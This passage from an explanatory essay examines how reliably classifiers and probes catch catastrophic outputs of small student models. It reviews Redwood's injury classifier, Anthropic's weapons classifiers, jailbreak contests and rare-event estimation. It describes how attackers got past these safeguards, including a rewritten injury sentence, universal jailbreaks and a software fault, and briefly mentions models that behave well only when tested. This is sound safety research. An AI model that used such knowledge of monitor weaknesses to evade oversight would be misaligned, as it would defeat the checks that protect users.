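The closest results come from the smaller models in the high-stakes test, where the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an average AUROC of 0.887, slightly below the 0.916 of the probe on the larger model. The 8B probe did better than separate classifiers with about 1 billion parameters. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested dedicated classifiers that used as little as 0.6% of the main model's compute, but only on weapons requests.

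Shrinking a model may hurt its ability to recognize stakes less than its ability to recognize its own mistakes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that grades answers, and measured how well its confidence separated its errors from its correct judgments. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 across five benchmarks. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the stakes probe, but the gap fits the second view.

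Distillation could still remove the knowledge the probe depends on, such as the danger of combining phenelzine with aged cheese. The average AUROC would barely fall, because most high-stakes inputs have more obvious signs.

To settle the question, researchers would start with a distilled student and an unfiltered sample of its traffic. They would add enough rare high-stakes inputs to measure misses, keep the ambiguous cases, and have experts who know the user's full situation judge the stakes. They would then train one probe on the student and another on the teacher, and set both to escalate the same share of ordinary traffic.

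The most important measurement would be the detection rate on high-stakes inputs that the student gets wrong with high confidence. Suppose the student's probe flags 900 of 1,000 high-stakes inputs, but only 20 of the 50 on which the student is confidently wrong. Its overall detection rate would be 90%, but it would miss 30 of the 50 dangerous errors. If the teacher's probe flagged 45 of the 50, the problem would be the student's activations, and the developer would need a separate classifier that uses information the student lacks. If both probes flagged about 45, a probe on the student would be a useful safeguard that takes little compute.

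The researchers should also check what happens after escalation. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) calls an escalation wasted if the small model was already right, and harmful if the large model replaces that right answer with a wrong one. Most escalations triggered by high stakes will be wasted, which a developer can accept. Harmful escalations are more serious, because on high-stakes inputs the large model's mistake could cause the catastrophe the system is meant to prevent.

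## Can missed catastrophes be made rare enough, and measured?

On the third view, a catastrophe detector must miss so few catastrophes that a heavily used system will probably never let one through, and developers need evidence of this before they deploy the system. Redwood Research tried to build such a detector in 2022, using injuries in short stories as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes.

### The injury classifier

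*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth without introducing a physical injury to any character. The researchers chose injuries because ordinary people can easily recognize them, although nobody can define them in a formula.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on fan fiction, generated the fourth sentence. A classifier with 304 million parameters then used all four sentences to estimate the probability that the last one introduced an injury. The team trained the classifier on about 166,000 examples labeled by contractors, a tenth of which were injurious. When contractors were unsure, the team counted the example as an injury.

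The team then looked for the lowest threshold that left the stories about as good as before. Human raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, so the filter barely reduced quality. This allowed the system to throw out any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones.

The filter cut the share of sentences that introduced an injury from 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%, about 800 times lower, before any adversarial training. Most of the reduction came from the filter's low threshold. The threshold could be set that low because a story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the system could draw another sentence whenever the filter rejected one. In a student-teacher system, the same false-alarm rate would send a quarter of the harmless inputs to the teacher.

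The 0.003% comes from a random test set of about 100,000 examples, in which the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Each redraw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury, so the team gave more weight to openings that lead to many rejections instead of simply dividing 2 by 100,000. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.007%, which the team warned is probably too narrow.

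### Three rounds of attacks

The team collected examples for the adversarial training in three ways. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier scored below 5%. GPT-3 then paraphrased these into 12,514 more. Finally, contractors rewrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. People labeled all the results because many contained no injury.

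The team added one source at a time and removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so every classifier trained on the same amount of data. The table compares the original classifier with the one trained on all three sources.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
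| Injuries missed in the random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated rate of injuries in the filtered stories | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| False-alarm rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that the training fixed old failures without creating many new ones. But a contractor could still find a failure in under half an hour, and the difference between the failure rates of 0.003% and 0.002% is well within the margin of error.

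The labels also limited what the random test could measure. Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers, which together made nine misses on only four examples. The team considered just one of the four clearly injurious. In another, a character tells someone that he "didn't look so good" last time, which may mean he was hurt or only drunk.

### The team's later verdict

A few months later, Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), gave a much less favorable account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, but they fell well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random examples or eliminated flagrant failures. Ziegler regretted that the team's first announcement had been too positive.

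After the paper came out, his colleague Nate Thomas took about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the 0.18% threshold, so the system would have accepted it.

Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. A classifier can do well on such examples by rating text as riskier whenever it detects the trick, without getting better at recognizing injuries elsewhere. That would explain why the attacks took longer while the random failure rate stayed the same.

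One of the three changes Ziegler proposed was to train on the worst failures. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had died the day before. Rewarding them for describing severe injuries would have produced more useful examples.

He also recommended updating the classifier much more often, which the team had done only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool. With many small updates, each trick would soon stop working and the contractors would have to find new ones. Eventually, only examples that resembled ordinary text would get past the classifier, and the classifier could no longer rely on their style.

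His last proposal was to choose catastrophes that require competence. A classifier can let an injury through because it doesn't understand the sentence. But hacking into a data center takes skill, so a system too weak to understand the task can't do it by accident. The team could have come closer to this by counting only vividly described injuries and training the story writer itself to avoid them.

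The first two changes would also apply to escalation. For example, a bank could reward its testers for the largest loss they get past the detector, and retrain the detector every day. The third would make the experiment less relevant, because it removes what Christiano calls benign failures, such as a tenfold overdose, which are the ones escalation is meant to catch.

### Was the classifier too small?

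The experiment may show only that a small model could not learn the task. Ziegler reported that the classifier failed to fit even the adversarial examples it trained on. At a threshold of 50%, it labeled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although most such rewrites contained an injury. In the discussion under Ziegler's post, Quintin Pope wrote that GPT-3, a far larger model, missed the injury in the exploding-eyes passage when he asked about it directly, but found it when he had it go through the text step by step.

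Thomas replied that a different model will naturally catch an attack designed for Redwood's classifier, and that the relevant test is how long it takes to find a failure by attacking the model developers actually use. Ziegler and colleagues took a similar position in the published paper. They expected larger models to make far fewer mistakes, but thought the situation would remain qualitatively the same, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

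This objection makes the result less informative about adversarial training in general, but more relevant to small student models. Developers choose small detectors deliberately, and more rounds of attack won't help a model that lacks the capacity to learn from them. Today's small models are much better than the one Redwood used, so they could probably learn the injury task. It is less clear whether they could learn every dangerous combination of drugs. Working through each input step by step would help, but it would take more compute.

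### What attackers found in 2025 and 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's classifiers for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the first of these, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They also had a language model invent new attacks and added those to the training data, which is a form of adversarial training.

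Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* method, meaning one that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model provides. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of attacks that it had not trained on, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic reports that a later public contest produced one universal method.

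Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four later systems, ending with the probe-based one that screens real traffic. They counted a failure as serious if a single method produced harmful answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts by attackers | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
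| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Even this calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't, because attackers learn from each one.

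The results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the contest found a universal method against the third system in the table, but experts outside the contest found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Automated attackers have since become stronger than the human contestants. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal search method that would find at least as much as all its contest participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal in October. The comparison covered eight challenges and three generations of deployed classifiers, for 24 combinations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the automated system found a more serious failure than the best human entry in 23 combinations, tied in the other, and took 24 to 48 hours. According to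 *Anthropic新AI红客来了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi), human testers in one contest had spent 430 hours over seven weeks and found a severe failure on only one of eight questions and weaker failures on three.

This helps adversarial training, because human effort was one of Redwood's main bottlenecks. With a fast automated adversary, a developer can run the many small rounds that Ziegler wanted. But it also means that these classifiers had serious failures that months of human testing had missed, so how much a long search without a failure should reassure us depends on how capable the searcher is.

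A high score against a known attack is even weaker evidence of how well a system handles unknown ones. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one technique in over 99% of cases. Blocking it was important because it had led the United States to impose export controls on the models, but the figure only measures how well the classifier stops an attack Anthropic already knew about.

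Weapons classifiers have a harder job than most catastrophe detectors in one respect, because people deliberately try to fool them. A nurse who asks the student about a dose isn't trying to trick it. But attackers concentrate on what they want to obtain. They have no reason to test whether a detector misses the danger of combining a cheese board with phenelzine, so their failure to find a gap is no evidence about mistakes of that kind.

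### How many tests a low failure rate requires

Random testing avoids this dependence on the attacker's skill, but takes an enormous number of trials. Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs, and a developer tests it on n independent random inputs. The chance of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)^n.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

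p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand clean trials show that the rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million clean trials. If a person has to label each one for 30 cents, the test costs $900,000, and the developer has to repeat it after any substantial change to the system.

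With two misses, the bound rises to about 6.3/n, so Redwood's 2 misses in 2,447 injuries are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.26%, three times the measured 0.08%. Ziegler and colleagues noted that on 100,000 examples, their best classifier made two mistakes and their worst made three. Random testing on that scale could not have detected a real improvement.

Measuring a detector's miss rate on real traffic is harder still, because only dangerous cases count. To show that the detector misses fewer than one in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 dangerous cases with no misses. If one input in 10,000 is dangerous, finding that many means going through 30 million inputs.

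The bound also applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test data. A bank that tests its system in March learns little about a type of fraud that begins in April. *SCARCE* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by asking how often a chatbot would break its safety rules if a given fraction of its users were adversarial. The answer changes with the mix of users, so there is no single failure rate to measure.

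### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

An upper bound is enough to approve a system, but comparing two systems requires an actual estimate of the failure rate. With ordinary sampling, estimating a probability p to within a relative error r takes about

1/(p × r²)

samples. For a probability of one in 100,000 and an error of 10%, this is ten million, the figure that *SCARCE* gives. A rougher estimate needs fewer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the number at around a million for the same probability, which would produce about ten failures.

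Researchers have several ways to reduce these numbers. One is to break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one payment in ten is large, one large payment in ten goes to a new account, and so on through six such steps that end in a loss. The loss has a probability of one in a million, but a developer can estimate the probability of each step from a few thousand payments that have reached it. Finding the right steps is difficult. Experts normally have to design them, but *SCARCE* learns them from data.

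The weighted ensemble method applies a similar idea to the text a model writes. It uses the model's internal activations to find unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event, then samples more continuations of them.

Another approach, *importance sampling*, makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a model proposes a fatal dose once in a million answers, and a modified copy does so once in a hundred. In 10,000 answers, the copy produces about 100 fatal doses. If each was 10,000 times less likely under the original model, it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The total is 0.01 failures in 10,000 answers, or one in a million, the original model's true rate.

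Developers often need examples of the failure to build such a copy, but they may be unable to find any. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) avoids this problem by training the copy toward a measurable substitute for the failure. The method estimates how often the model fails on a given input, but it doesn't identify which of the millions of possible inputs to examine. For confident mistakes, choosing those inputs is usually the harder part.

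All these methods can also produce estimates that are much too low. If the modified copy only ever makes mistakes with common drugs, a rare interaction won't appear in the samples and adds nothing to the total. Adversarial search can find such failures, but as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure does not show how probable failures are. A developer therefore needs adversarial search to discover new kinds of failure and sampling to estimate how common they are.

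### Estimating the risk from the model's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research nonprofit, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without observing one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of its researchers, describes a plan in which developers would calculate the probability from a network's weights and a description of the inputs it will receive, then train the network until the estimate is acceptably small.

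Such an estimate has to be *mechanistic*, which ARC explains as never assuming that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. A tester breaks this rule by seeing a low error rate on 100 random inputs and concluding that the average error is low. The restriction matters most for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

A calculation can sometimes replace sampling. Suppose a network outputs a danger score, and its weights imply that the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance of a score above 5 is then about one in 3.5 million. A developer can look this up in a table without running the network, whereas random testing would take tens of millions of runs to measure it with any accuracy.

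ARC can do something like this for one kind of network, the *multilayer perceptron*, in which each layer combines the numbers from the previous one using a grid of weights and then applies a simple function to the results. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates summary statistics, such as the mean and variance, for each layer in turn, using those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this takes less computation than sampling for the same accuracy when the layers are wide and the weights are random. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the advantage can extend to rare events.

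The method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, before any training. If it worked throughout training, it could help with distillation's neglect of rare inputs. A developer could add the estimated probability of a dangerous event to the training loss, and the student might learn to avoid the event without ever encountering it. The team has demonstrated a small version of distillation with such estimates, but not for a student of practical size.

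ARC still needs estimators for other kinds of network, including the transformers behind today's language models. It also needs a way to identify the structure that training adds to the weights and include it in the estimate. ARC concedes in the post that it doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of this. Reading the finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone reading its code can learn only what it does on each input. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training.

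The calculation also requires a description of real inputs. Analyzing a model's weights cannot reveal how often people ask about drug doses, so ARC would learn this from samples. ARC considers this safe because the world, unlike the model, has not been optimized to look good to developers. Sampling seems less safe for a bank, because fraudsters write their emails to look legitimate.

Finally, the program needs a mathematical definition of a catastrophe, which ARC calls the most neglected part of its work. The definition can be slow and impractical to compute, so for escalation the teacher's verdict could perhaps serve as the definition, though it would include any mistakes the teacher makes. ARC's program doesn't yet offer anything a developer could apply to a working student.

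### What a detector would need to demonstrate

Suppose a service expects 100 million inputs, and the student would propose a catastrophic output on one in a million of them, or 100 in total. The developer wants at most a 10% chance that any of these outputs gets through, and the teacher can handle 1% of the inputs. The table shows what the detector would have to achieve and what evidence would support a claim that it does.

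| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | At most 0.1% | About 3,000 catastrophic outputs from this student, with none missed |
| False-alarm rate | At most 1% | A random sample of ordinary traffic, including ambiguous cases |
| Speed | A decision before the output takes effect, for a small part of the student's compute | Measurements of delay and compute at the busiest times |
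| Unfamiliar inputs | A miss rate of at most 0.1% on kinds of catastrophe absent from training | Tests that leave out one whole kind at a time, and repeated searches by new attackers |

The false-alarm rate is the easiest to check. If 1,000 of 100,000 harmless inputs were flagged, the rate would be estimated at between 0.94% and 1.06%. But it is only meaningful alongside the miss rate at the same threshold. Redwood's classifier had a measured miss rate of 0.08%, which would be good enough here, but it would send about 25 million harmless inputs to the teacher. The best probe for high stakes kept false alarms to 1% but missed more than half of the dangerous inputs.

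The miss rate is the hardest to measure. If catastrophic outputs occur once in a million inputs, a developer would need three billion random inputs to collect 3,000 of them. The test cases must therefore come from adversarial search, importance sampling or past incidents, and the 3/n bound applies to that collection instead of to real traffic. Developers can reduce this mismatch by combining sources that are likely to leave out different kinds of cases, but no published method eliminates it.

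Misses can also be measured against a stronger detector, although this leaves out any that both detectors overlook. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation for misuse immediately after it responds. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method takes little compute, because the model has already processed the conversation, and it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

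Self-assessment also shows why speed matters. It comes after the response, which is soon enough to investigate a misuser but too late to stop a bank transfer, unless the bank holds the payment until the assessment is complete.

For unfamiliar inputs, the developer should report results separately for each omitted kind of catastrophe, because an average could hide a complete failure on one of them. For the searches, the developer should report the hours spent, the tools used and the severity of the worst failure, so that readers can judge how thorough the searches were.

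The detector also has to cover all traffic. In the first test of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, one apparently successful attack exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. More seriously, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. A developer therefore needs to regularly send harmless test inputs that should trigger a flag, to check that the detector is running on every route to the student and that a flag actually stops the output.
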